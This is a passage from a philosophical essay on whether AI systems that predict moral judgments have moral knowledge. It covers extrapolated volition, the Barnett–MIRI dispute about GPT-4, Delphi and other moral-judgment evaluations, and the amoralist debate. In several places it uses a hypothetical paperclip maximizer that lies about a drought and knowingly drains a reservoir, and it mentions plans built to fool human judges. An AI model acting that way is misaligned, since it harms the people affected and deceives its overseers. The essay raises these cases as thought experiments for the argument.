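It is hard to say what could justify the change from 40 to 95 percent. The machine can find out what is in the envelope by studying Bostrom or opening it. But if it doesn't know what "right" means, it doesn't know what would count as evidence that an act is right. Human verdicts are good evidence on some metaethical views and poor evidence on others. Arbital similarly objects that programmers must give a machine a question it can compute, and the word "right" is not one. A defender might reply that children learn the word without a definition, so a machine could learn it from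 how people use it. Whether that would work depends on what fixes the word's reference. If error theorists are correct, nothing is right, and the instruction gives the machine no guidance.

### Choosing the ideal conditions

Anyone who defines rightness by idealized approval has to decide which conditions are ideal, and it is hard to do this without relying on moral judgments. Firth's observer is dispassionate, presumably because passion can distort our view of what is right. But an abolitionist might think that her anger helped her see how wrong slavery was, and so might prefer an observer who could get angry.

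Railton's requirement that everyone's interests count equally is also a moral commitment. A slaveholder who thinks his own interests matter more would reject it. Railton accepts this and says his argument for moral realism presupposes a particular moral theory.

Predicting what people would approve of given "more information" and "more arguments" still requires judging which information and arguments to include. Arbital points out that certain patterns of rotating spirals might in effect hack a human brain and change the person's mind. Nobody would call that reflection, so the extrapolation should include valid arguments and exclude things that merely change people's minds. The spirals are easy to exclude, but a harrowing film about slaughterhouses is harder to classify, because it might show viewers what they had been ignoring or it might overwhelm their judgment.

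Arbital's answer is to use the standards for good arguments that we would ourselves endorse. Yudkowsky's formula similarly extrapolates our wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". This avoids imposing an outsider's idea of good reflection, but people's own ideas of it can be bad. Suppose the slaveholders think reflecting well means studying scripture under preachers who defend slavery. If the predictor uses their standard, it may forecast that they would approve of slavery more firmly than before. Using a better standard would require someone to judge which standard is better.

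*Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, a draft essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a historical example of moral development going wrong. In China, it says, people competed to show devotion to their parents, until they held up as a moral example someone who had cut off a piece of his own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. The essay suggests that such changes feel like moral progress to the people involved. An accurate forecast of how a community's values would develop might therefore describe a community getting worse.

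Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's account of what is intrinsically good for a person faces a related dilemma, because it either has little normative force for that person or is circular. For example, A+ might advise A to take up a hobby that A finds pointless. If A+ is simply A with more facts, A can ask why A+'s desire should have authority over him. Answering that A+ wants only what is worth wanting would be circular, because it uses the idea that the account is meant to explain. Railton would probably reply by appealing to psychology. He thinks that people who became vividly convinced that full reflection did not support a desire would usually feel this as a reason against acting on it.

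We could also accept that choosing the conditions involves moral judgment. We might propose some conditions, see what they imply about slavery and other cases, and revise the conditions or our views of the cases until the two are consistent. This method, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, may be a sensible way for people to do ethics. But it doesn't show that prediction alone leads to moral knowledge, because the predictor would need some moral judgment, its own or ours, to select which responses to predict.

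### Whether idealized people would agree

Even if we take full information as the ideal condition, there may be no single answer to what a person would approve of. Suppose Ana learns everything there is to know about meat. If she starts in a slaughterhouse, she is so disturbed that she hears everything farmers later tell her as an excuse. If she starts by living with a farming family, she comes to see the slaughterhouse as a sad necessity. She ends up with the same facts either way, but she condemns eating meat only if she saw the slaughterhouse first.

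Railton hopes that we can use small changes as a guide here. We can be fairly sure that Lonnie would stop wanting the milk if he learned what it would do to him, and perhaps a long series of such changes would take us to Lonnie-Plus. Railton says this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end, and he admits that this is a big "if". He also allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case several lives could be equally good for A. But this covers only a single adviser who is indifferent between the options, not Ana's case, where two fully informed versions of her disagree.

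His second reason for optimism is that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires. If full information determined all of a person's beliefs, it might determine most of their desires too. But the correlation may arise partly because desires affect what people come to believe. People who want to be farmers, for example, learn different things from people who want to be vets.

People might also disagree with one another after perfect reflection. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) describes this failure to converge as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. Two fully informed people might disagree because they care to different degrees about freedom and safety, so the problem can arise without exotic minds such as the coherent eccentrics that the philosopher Sharon Street has imagined.

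If idealized people disagree, one response is to say that value differs from group to group, which makes the theory relativist. Another is to count only what they agree on. Yudkowsky's machine does something like this by leaving options open where people's wishes diverge. That may be a reasonable precaution for a machine, but it is less satisfactory as a theory of rightness. If half of all idealized people would condemn eating meat and half would not, we still want to know whether it is wrong. We could say that there is no fact of the matter, that eating meat is permissible because there is no agreed objection, or that each group is right by its own standard. Someone could predict the split exactly and still not know which of these answers to give.

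### Checking a forecast of responses nobody has given

Researchers can test whether an AI system predicts the verdicts people actually give, but they can't ask a fully informed Tomas about the mussels. Two predictors might therefore have identical track records, because they agree on every verdict anyone ever gives, yet disagree completely about what people would conclude under ideal conditions.

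We can test some of the shorter steps, for example by telling Lonnie that he is dehydrated and seeing whether he puts down the milk. Railton warns that even such a test can disturb what it measures, because giving people information may change their psychology in other ways, and merely asking them to reflect on their preferences can alter those preferences. Relying on many short steps is also risky. Suppose a forecast of idealized approval requires 100 steps, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right, and a single mistake would spoil the result. The whole forecast then has a 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, chance of being right.

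Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated volition to their present self. At a short distance, they would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. A person can confirm a short-distance forecast of their volition, but these forecasts are usually the least surprising. We would learn far more from a forecast that overturned most of our moral beliefs, if it were true, but we would have little means of checking it.

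Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because we are bad at it and too inclined to interfere with others for their own good. He says we should not believe a politician who claims to be doing what someone really wants while that person protests. He accepts that different precautions apply to a superintelligence. But if a superintelligence told us that we would approve of its plans after a thousand years of reflection, we would still need some reason to trust it other than our own agreement.

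We could check the predictor's method instead of its result. This could involve examining how it models people, testing it on cases where people have changed their minds, and seeing whether it forecast both the outcome and the arguments that persuaded them. This would be useful evidence, but mostly about changes no larger than those people have already gone through.

### The dispute over GPT-4

The difference between people's current judgments and what they would approve of after reflection became important in a dispute that Matthew Barnett began in 2023. He argued that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year, was evidence that human values are easier to specify than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected. MIRI had published Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal.

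Barnett distinguished between an AI that understands human values and a usable function that specifies them. An AI could understand our values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. A usable function would take a description of any outcome and score how good it was, and engineers could then, at least hypothetically, connect it to a machine that pursued the highest-scoring outcomes. Barnett did not accuse MIRI of thinking an advanced AI would fail to understand people.

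Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to providing such a function. A user could describe an outcome and ask whether it was good, and the answers seemed to him nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He contrasted GPT-4's performance with earlier statements from MIRI. In 2016, Nate Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares presented the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia* as a fairly realistic picture of a badly specified goal. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Barnett expected that near-future AI systems would not make mistakes like the broom's.

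Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into a machine's preferences rather than just its predictions, and that the complexity of those values made this harder. Another participant objected that a short program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good. This would give the program a usable source of human judgments, but it would not solve much of the problem of making a powerful AI safe.

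Soares's reply bears more directly on idealized approval. He said it was easy to know that you should call for help if a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but hard to identify something that would still be worth having if a very powerful machine pursued it as far as it could. Such a machine might find a plan that looked wonderful to human judges but was terrible. A function that reproduced those judges' verdicts would give the plan a high score.

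Barnett answered that ordinary people can presumably identify what is worth pursuing, and that GPT-4 could nearly match them. Soares denied that people can do this directly, but thought sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by specifying a process for working out what is valuable instead of describing what is valuable. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal of this kind.

Another commenter suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the others meant what people say when asked about their values or what they would do in various situations. The MIRI researchers meant what people would conclude after something like coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 could describe values in the first sense, and so could a random passer-by. The commenter thought that describing them in the second sense would require new moral ideas, which would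 be as hard to find as new scientific ones, and was not sure that this second notion was coherent.

This explains much of the disagreement, but Barnett had reasons to think that present judgments mattered. Yudkowsky had described the complexity of "all the judgments you would make" in an earlier essay, which sounds like ordinary human judgment. Barnett also pointed out that MIRI researchers had discussed building machines for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without harmful side effects. A machine might do that safely without knowing what humanity would conclude after long reflection. GPT-4's ability to work out what users meant was evidence for his view on this narrower question, but much weaker evidence about idealized approval, since nobody had a set of correct answers to compare with GPT-4's.

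More capable models have since replaced GPT-4, but better answers to today's moral questions would not settle that part of the dispute. Barnett asked his critics to name some moral reflection that people could do but AI models still could not do by about 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before about 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next models to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition without having read about it. He thought that even if one did, it would matter whose reflection the machine relied on, because small errors in a model's representation of how people reflect could lead to very different conclusions.

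As of January 2026, LessWrong contributors discussing *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems* still disagreed about the underlying philosophy. The essay argues that alignment researchers are too confident in their own metaethical views and too ready to build on them. One respondent called morality "under-defined" rather than unsolved, and said that his own work had left him satisfied on the subject. Another recommended the work of June Ku, Vanessa Kosoy and Tamsin Leake, who have each developed proposals in the tradition of coherent extrapolated volition.

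## What tests of AI systems that predict moral judgments show

Forecasts of the verdicts people actually give are easy to check, unlike forecasts of idealized approval. Researchers have been training and testing AI systems on this task for several years. No real system matches the argument's perfect predictor, but we can still ask what a high score on these tests is evidence of.

### Delphi

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi, an AI system they trained to predict the moral judgments of people in the United States. A user describes a situation, and Delphi returns a short verdict, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

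The researchers started with a language model that could already answer common-sense questions, because moral verdicts often depend on ordinary facts, such as what happens when a child touches a socket with a coin. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations that they had compiled from four earlier datasets. The judges were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and most were educated, white and based in the US. A program created some of the entries by altering human judgments. For example, it changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and the researchers trained Delphi to reject the second version.

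Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 92.8 percent accurate on situations it had not seen in training. They had three crowdworkers judge each of 1,000 answers and counted an answer as correct if the majority found it plausible. GPT-4, whose moral answers Barnett considered nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's, scored 79.5 percent, but the researchers gave it no examples of the answers they wanted. The older GPT-3 scored 60.2 percent without examples and 82.8 percent with them, so part of Delphi's lead may come from its familiarity with the format and with this group of judges.

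Delphi's verdicts also change with context. It labels killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child "wrong". The researchers wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context. Whenever an added detail made people's judgments more or less favourable, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction. Agreement was 74.5 percent when the researchers also compared how far the judgments moved.

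The public soon found bad answers on Delphi's website. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, and visitors easily prompted racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days, the website had a disclaimer. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe other failures. For example, Delphi's verdict on eating with the left hand in India is "it is normal", though people there consider it unclean and offensive.

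The researchers also tested Delphi for bias with 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", which combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of the statements overall, and with about 6 percent of those about groups such as poor or homeless people. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it disagreed with only 0.2 percent. Some of the original disagreements may therefore reflect how the world treats poor people rather than how it should treat them.

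### Whether matching verdicts is the right task

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) uses an early version of Delphi to argue that any system for predicting moral judgments is "unsafe at any accuracy". Some of the paper's objections concern the data. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", but an allergic person who drinks it is not doing anything unethical. A short description can also leave out circumstances that affect people's verdicts. The paper cites an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than when they read about them.

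Better data might fix these problems, but the main objection would remain even if Delphi predicted every verdict correctly. Talat and colleagues compare Delphi with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the true weight. They think it is a mistake to treat moral judgments the same way, because a moral question has no single answer we can verify by observation. They add that the average view may be unjust. In some parts of Europe, most people are prejudiced against Roma people, and a system trained on their judgments could learn the same prejudice.

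The point about prejudice is stronger. Averaging guesses works when some people guess too high and others too low, and their errors cancel. It would fail even for an ox's weight if a thick coat led everyone to overestimate it. Similarly, averaging won't remove a prejudice that most people share, whether or not moral questions have single correct answers.

Talat and colleagues also argue that societies form their moral views through debate. People came to reject slavery because some of them disputed what most others believed, and a summary of existing verdicts cannot replace that debate. If a neighbour tells you that you acted wrongly, you can ask for her reasons and answer them, but Delphi's verdict combines the judgments of many crowdworkers, none of whom has to defend it.

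Another objection, from Talat and colleagues, is that Delphi's output is a moral prescription, whatever its designers intended. For killing a bear to please a child, Delphi's output is "it's wrong". A survey researcher who learns that most people condemn the act will report that most people condemn it. That report describes what people believe, as does "Augustine believed that stealing pears is wrong". Delphi's output is a moral claim, like "Stealing pears is morally wrong".

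In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues respond to such objections by saying that they designed Delphi to predict moral judgments, not to prescribe a "moral truth", and that they do not necessarily endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank. They think learning from many people's verdicts leaves less room for the researchers' own values than programming in moral principles would. But they accept that crowdworkers can share prejudices, and they agree with the philosopher John Rawls that general principles should sometimes correct judgments about particular cases.

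This answers the objection about meaning if users read "it's wrong" as short for "most of these crowdworkers would call it wrong". On that reading, Delphi is a weather model in Frank and Klincewicz's sense, and its accuracy measures how well it forecasts the crowdworkers' judgments. A high score is then evidence of moral knowledge only if we have some reason to trust those judgments.

Jiang and colleagues also tried adding principles. One version of Delphi breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on them, applies ten moral rules such as "do not kill", and selects the overall verdict that best fits the results. This version was 3.7 percent more accurate than the original on provocative questions from the public website, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, but 2.0 percent less accurate on the Norm Bank.

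### Rewording the scenarios

A system can also get a high score by recognizing familiar sentences. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues compared people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios from psychological studies with ratings from GPT-3.5, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly in step. Some researchers took this as a sign that language models could replace human participants in certain experiments.

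In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models did well because similar sentences were common in their training data. They changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios so that each sentence looked much the same but meant something different. They then asked 374 people in the US to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

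The researchers collected ratings from four language models as well. One of them, Centaur, is a version of the model Llama 3.1 with further training on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. These are the average ratings from people and from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for four scenarios, before and after the change:

| Original scenario | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
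| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | "shame" to "shave" | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | "wrongfully" to "rightfully" | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its owner | "owner" to "key" | 3.36 to −0.47 | 3.64 to 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | "stray cats" to "rats" | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |

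Across all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings changed by 2.20 points. The models' ratings changed less, and their correlation with people's ratings fell sharply:

| Model | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

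GPT-4o-mini's ratings seem to have depended on how the sentences looked, much as the tank-spotting network's answers depended on the weather. Schröder and colleagues' general explanation is that language models learn from sequences of words, so we should expect them to do well on sequences that look like those they have seen, which may differ from those with similar meanings.

The evidence is less clear for Llama and Centaur. One statistical comparison by Schröder and colleagues did not clearly show that these models' ratings of the reworded scenarios followed their ratings of the originals more closely than people's did, but a second analysis found that the rewording affected people and these two models differently. Some of the reworded scenarios are strange, such as one in which a man stops his wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens". More capable models have since replaced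 all four, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

This experiment doesn't refute the argument from prediction, which assumes a predictor that is also right about new cases. But GPT-4o-mini could reach a correlation of 0.99 on the original scenarios and still give nearly the same rating to shaming a man and shaving him. A good score on a fixed list of scenarios is therefore poor evidence that a real system will be right about new ones.

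### Testing reasons instead of verdicts

Some researchers want to test how a system reaches its verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. In all but one, the models are asked for verdicts, and 52 compare the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowdworkers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so a model can lose marks for a defensible answer. Only ten papers check whether a verdict is reasonable regardless of whether it matches the reference.

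Snoswell and colleagues also object that the scenarios usually point out what matters. If a model has to judge someone who promised to visit a sick aunt and went to a concert instead, the description has already picked out the promise and the illness. In real life, the promise might be one line in a week of messages about work and shopping, and the hard part would be noticing it. By their count, only one paper gives a model a raw stream of information like this, and only three test whether it can tell that it needs more information before judging. They recommend more such tests, as well as tests of whether a model reasons well, judges consistently and can adopt different moral outlooks when a user asks.

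In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, draw a related distinction between moral performance and moral competence. A model shows moral performance if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence if it does so on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

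UAB, a co-author's university, gives the example in its account of the roadmap of a model that decides how to allocate organ transplants. Suppose the model chooses the right patient in every test case. It may have learned to weigh medical need and the chance of survival. But if the patients in greatest need happened to have the longest files, it may have learned to choose the longest file. It would then perform just as well until someone with a minor condition and a long file joined the waiting list. This is why Haas and colleagues think competence would be the best evidence that a model will continue to perform well.

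They recommend both adversarial evaluations, which try to make a model fail, and confirmatory ones, which look for positive evidence of competence. Schröder and colleagues' rewording is a simple adversarial evaluation. It revealed models whose answers did not depend, as people's did, on whether someone was catching cats or rats.

The paperclip maximizer could pass tests of both kinds. To predict that the residents will condemn it for draining the reservoir, it has to take into account that they will be thirsty, that they depend on the water and that the story about a drought is a lie. If any of these facts changed, its forecast would change too. It could give the residents' reasons as well as their verdict, and pick out the one message in a week's worth that they would care about. These tests can catch a system that bases its verdicts on file length, but they can't distinguish an agent that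 knows what is right from one that perfectly predicts what people will say and why.

Testing an AI's behaviour doesn't show whether it knows what is moral either. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. The paperclip maximizer has this ability, since it could leave the reservoir alone and would do so if that led to more paperclips. If it drains the reservoir, we learn what it wants, but not whether it knows that the act is wrong.

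### Looking inside the models

Researchers have also examined how language models work internally. At each stage of processing, a model represents text as a long list of numbers. Researchers can look for patterns in these numbers and change the numbers to see whether the model's verdict changes.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used a psychological theory that divides people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and represented each concern as a direction in the space of a model's possible internal states. To find the direction for fairness, for example, they averaged the model's internal states over scenarios about fairness and subtracted the average over other scenarios. They then checked the directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled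 by moral concern, and found that the models distinguish the concerns in much the way people do. Pushing a model's internal state along one of the directions also changed its moral answers in predictable ways. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models do more than mimic moral language.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied three smaller models with six simple classifiers. Each classifier learned to separate sentences about one kind of moral concern from neutral sentences, using only the model's internal numbers. The directions the six classifiers learned were distinct but overlapped, with an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a similar set of non-moral concepts. On this scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Reblitz-Richardson allows that the directions may overlap because moral sentences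 are emotionally charged rather than because they are about morality.

A difference in how a model processes moral and neutral sentences may reflect judgments of conduct in general, since a sentence about bad manners invites such a judgment just as one about theft does. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) therefore compares several kinds of judgment, using pairs of phrases that differ by only a word or so, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. The difference is moral in some pairs and a matter of prudence, manners, taste or evidence in others, and in a third group nobody's conduct is in question. Five people who did not know the purpose of each pair rated them, and 227 pairs passed this check.

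In each of 14 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues identified ten attention heads that strongly affected moral verdicts. (An attention head is a component that brings in information from earlier words.) They then measured these heads' share of the total effect on each kind of verdict. If the heads were specific to morality, their share should have been much larger for pairs of phrases about morality than for pairs about manners or prudence. The two shares were equal when the prompt included the word "morally", and the share for moral pairs was slightly smaller when it didn't. Removing the heads' output weakened the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter, whether or not the standard was moral.

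These models therefore use largely the same internal mechanisms to judge a theft, a risky shortcut and a rude remark. They can still tell apart the kinds of standard involved. When the prompt asked which kind a phrase concerned, each model favoured the human raters' answer 81 to 92 percent of the time. Liga and colleagues also examined internal features that had seemed to detect moral content, and found that most responded mainly to the word "morally" in the prompt.

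The shared machinery is not evidence that the models lack moral knowledge. Psychologists disagree about whether people judge morality with a separate capacity or with a general one for evaluating conduct, and people could know right from wrong either way. Separate machinery would not be evidence of moral knowledge either. A model that predicts what people call unfair probably needs some internal representation of it. Finding that representation would help explain how the model makes its predictions, but it would not show whether people are right about what is unfair.

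### When the verdicts are wrong

Most of these tests measure success by agreement with people, so they can't show when those people are wrong. Delphi's accuracy of 92.8 percent means that the crowdworkers rejected about 72 of its 1,000 answers. Some of those 72 may have been better than the crowdworkers' verdicts, and some of the other 928 may be prejudices that Delphi learned from people like them, but the score would be the same either way, as in the slaveholding town.

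The human ratings that Schröder and colleagues collected may contain mistakes. People rated executing a squad of surrendering enemy troops −2.49 on average, though they disagreed widely. GPT-4o-mini rated it −4 every time. That is an error of 1.51 points if the human average is the standard, but −4 may well be the better answer.

In one of the reworded scenarios, someone helps a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection. People rated this 1.76 on average, on the ethical side of the scale, perhaps because many of them read it as helping him across. GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.60. A model that rated it −3 because of the danger would have been much further from the human average than GPT-4o-mini was.

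We can suspect mistakes in these cases because we have our own views about killing prisoners and traffic. Similarly, when Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on human rights, they assumed that every group should have every right and counted any disagreement as evidence of bias. They did not ask crowdworkers whether homeless people have a right to own property. Their assumption allowed them to find errors that a comparison with the crowd's verdicts might have missed, but the test could not check whether the moral assumption itself was correct.

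Tests that do not rely on matching verdicts have similar limits. A slaveholder who applies his principles consistently would pass a test of consistency, and a test of reasonableness needs someone to decide which verdicts are reasonable. Tests of moral reasoning also need judges. As Schröder and colleagues report, a second study by Dillion and colleagues, from 2025, found that people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than an expert ethicist's. If people can recognize moral reasoning that is better than their own, these ratings are some evidence that GPT-4o's reasoning was good. But people may have preferred it because it was fluent or because it supported what they already believed. To find out, someone would have to read the arguments and judge whether they were good.

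## Whether moral knowledge requires caring or understanding

Suppose the paperclip maximizer predicts what the residents will say and also believes, on good grounds, that draining the reservoir is wrong. All its other moral beliefs are true as well. It still drains the reservoir, without any reluctance.

If moral knowledge is true, well-grounded moral belief, the maximizer knows that it is acting wrongly. Some philosophers would say this case is impossible, because an agent indifferent to wrongness can't really believe that anything is wrong. Others would accept that the maximizer believes its act is wrong but doubt that it understands why.

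### The amoralist

Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation, at least in a rational agent. *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* (Bromwich, 2013) illustrates its appeal with a friend who can't decide whether to vote. Just before the polls close, you convince him that he morally ought to. He says he is glad to have settled the question, then heads home to bed. If he explained that he knows he ought to vote but doesn't see why that gives him any motive to, we would be baffled and might doubt that he had been convinced.

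Internalists accept that people sometimes fail to do what they think is right. The friend might want to vote but be too tired to go. Similarly, the maximizer could believe that draining the reservoir is wrong and still drain it, provided the wrongness gave it some motivation to stop. But paperclips are its only final goal. It might avoid a wrong act because angry residents could sabotage the factory, but the wrongness itself would not motivate it.

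Externalists deny that moral judgments necessarily motivate. The externalist philosopher David Brink appeals to the amoralist, someone who judges acts right or wrong but doesn't care. He argues that amoralists are possible, so internalism is false because it rules them out. Everyday examples include a bully who accepts that he shouldn't taunt a classmate but does it anyway, and a mother with postpartum depression who believes it is wrong to neglect her baby but can't bring herself to feed the baby regularly. The bully is a weak example because he may feel some reluctance that his enjoyment outweighs. The mother is a better example if her depression has removed her motivation entirely.

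Michael Smith, an internalist, accepts that depression can leave someone judging an act right without being motivated to do it. In *The Moral Problem*, he therefore defends the weaker claim that anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. The depressed mother fits this claim because she falls short of her own standards, which counts as practical irrationality. Smith treats clear-headed amoralists differently, holding that they "try to make moral judgements but fail". If he is right, and the maximizer's indifference is not irrational, then the maximizer doesn't believe that draining the reservoir is wrong, even if it produces the sentence "Draining the reservoir is wrong."

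R. M. Hare had earlier thought that amoralists use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. When the bully calls taunting wrong, he means that other people call it "wrong", much as an atheist might ask a visitor to remove his hat because the chapel is "holy". On this view, the bully is making a claim about other people rather than a moral judgment of his own.

Some amoralists probably do use "wrong" to mean only what most people call wrong, but we can imagine one who doesn't. Suppose a retired politician has studied the arguments about factory farming and is convinced that it is wrong and that nearly everyone is mistaken about it. She can explain the mistakes its defenders make. She also eats bacon every morning, and this doesn't trouble her at all. She can't mean that factory farming is what most people call "wrong", because she knows they don't call it wrong.

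Hare's explanation fits an ordinary predictor better than it fits the politician. If the maximizer calls an act "wrong" only when it forecasts that people will condemn it, it is using the word in inverted commas. It could never conclude that an act is wrong if it predicts that everyone will approve of it.

Externalists still have to explain why moral judgments motivate most people most of the time. Their usual answer is that most people have a separate desire that the amoralist lacks, such as a general wish to do the right thing or a concern for other people's welfare. Smith objects that this can't properly explain why good people's motivation reliably changes when their judgments change. Suppose a good man becomes convinced that he should give his old clothes to the Red Cross instead of selling them, and immediately wants to do so. If he wants to only because he wants to do whatever is right,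 he seems to care more about being good than about the people who need the clothes.

But good people can be moved in more than one way. The man may already care about people who are cold, so learning how the Red Cross uses the clothes changes what he wants. At another time he may be unsure what matters, and a general wish to do right may motivate him until he works it out. Externalists don't have to explain every case the same way. On their view, the maximizer can know that an act is wrong and have none of these desires.

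### The speaker who has never seen colours

The main evidence that an amoralist makes moral judgments is that she uses moral words correctly. Smith argues that this is not enough. He compares her with a man blind from birth who uses a device to apply colour words reliably. The man calls the same things red as everyone else does, and does so because of the same surface properties. But some philosophers deny that he has mastered colour words, because he has never seen a colour. Similarly, an internalist can deny that the amoralist has mastered "wrong", even if she applies it to all the right acts.

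The blind man may have the concept of red, though he clearly doesn't know what red looks like. Suppose he tells a sighted friend on the phone that the jumper she left at his house is the red one. She learns its colour, which he seems to have known before she did. He can also learn that red is more like orange than like blue, and that people find it hard to read red letters on a green background. Similarly, Putnam, who couldn't tell an elm from a beech, could know that an elm was growing in his garden if a botanist told him.

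Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, describes a similar case involving pictures. After certain brain injuries, people can see the lines and colours in a picture but can't see it as a picture of anything. Such a person could in principle use a very long rule book that described the shapes of trees, flowers and bowls of fruit as positions on a grid. He could measure the lines on a canvas, look them up, and conclude that it shows a bowl of fruit. He would have good reasons for this conclusion, but he would have inferred it, whereas the rest of us simply see the fruit.

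If these people know what colour the jumper is and what the picture shows, the maximizer might know that draining the reservoir is wrong without responding to wrongness as we do. An internalist could reply that being moved is more central to judging an act wrong than seeing is to judging a jumper red. That may be so, but Smith's comparison with the blind man shows only that correct use of a word may leave something out, not that the missing part is motivation.

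Bromwich argues that someone can apply a word correctly without understanding the concept behind it. She borrows an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge about a man she calls Albert. Albert can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but he comes to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, that most would collapse if anyone sat on them, and that the usual view of their purpose is a delusion. Bromwich thinks he doesn't understand the concept of a sofa. So externalists can't assume that an amoralist who applies "wrong" to the right acts understands what the word means.

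Albert's problem is easy to identify, since he has false beliefs about what sofas are for. The retired politician has no comparable false beliefs about morality. She can explain that wrong acts are acts one ought not to do, that wrongness doesn't depend on getting caught, and that people usually feel guilty about it. Bromwich accepts that an amoralist need not have a strange theory like Albert's, and uses him only to show that someone can apply a word correctly without understanding it. His case weakens one argument for externalism, but gives no positive reason to think that the politician misunderstands "wrong".

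The politician might also have cared once. Richard Joyce discusses Eugenie, a Marquis de Sade character who has a sensitive conscience until libertines corrupt her. Afterwards she still calls charity "good" and debauchery "wicked", but she is now repelled by the good and attracted to the wicked. She is more like someone who went blind at thirty, and still knows what red is, than someone blind from birth. It would be strange to say that she forgot what "wicked" means when she stopped minding it. Many philosophers doubt that anyone could want evil for its own sake, but the argument also works if she merely becomes indifferent. It doesn't extend to the maximizer, which was never moved by wrongness.

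### Studies of psychopaths

Some philosophers have looked for real amoralists among psychopaths. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose traits include charm, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy, guilt or remorse. Denham describes Dan, a successful media figure and a friend of the psychologist Elton McNeil. At his best friend's funeral, Dan noticed that he felt nothing while everyone around him wept. That night he decided he wouldn't miss his parents either. He could talk like a caring friend, but moral considerations did not influence his behaviour.

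Much of the research on psychopaths' moral judgment uses a distinction between moral and conventional rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces philosophers' interest in it to work by the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators. To test whether people draw the distinction, researchers ask them whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) says that children as young as three can tell the difference. They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting would still be wrong.

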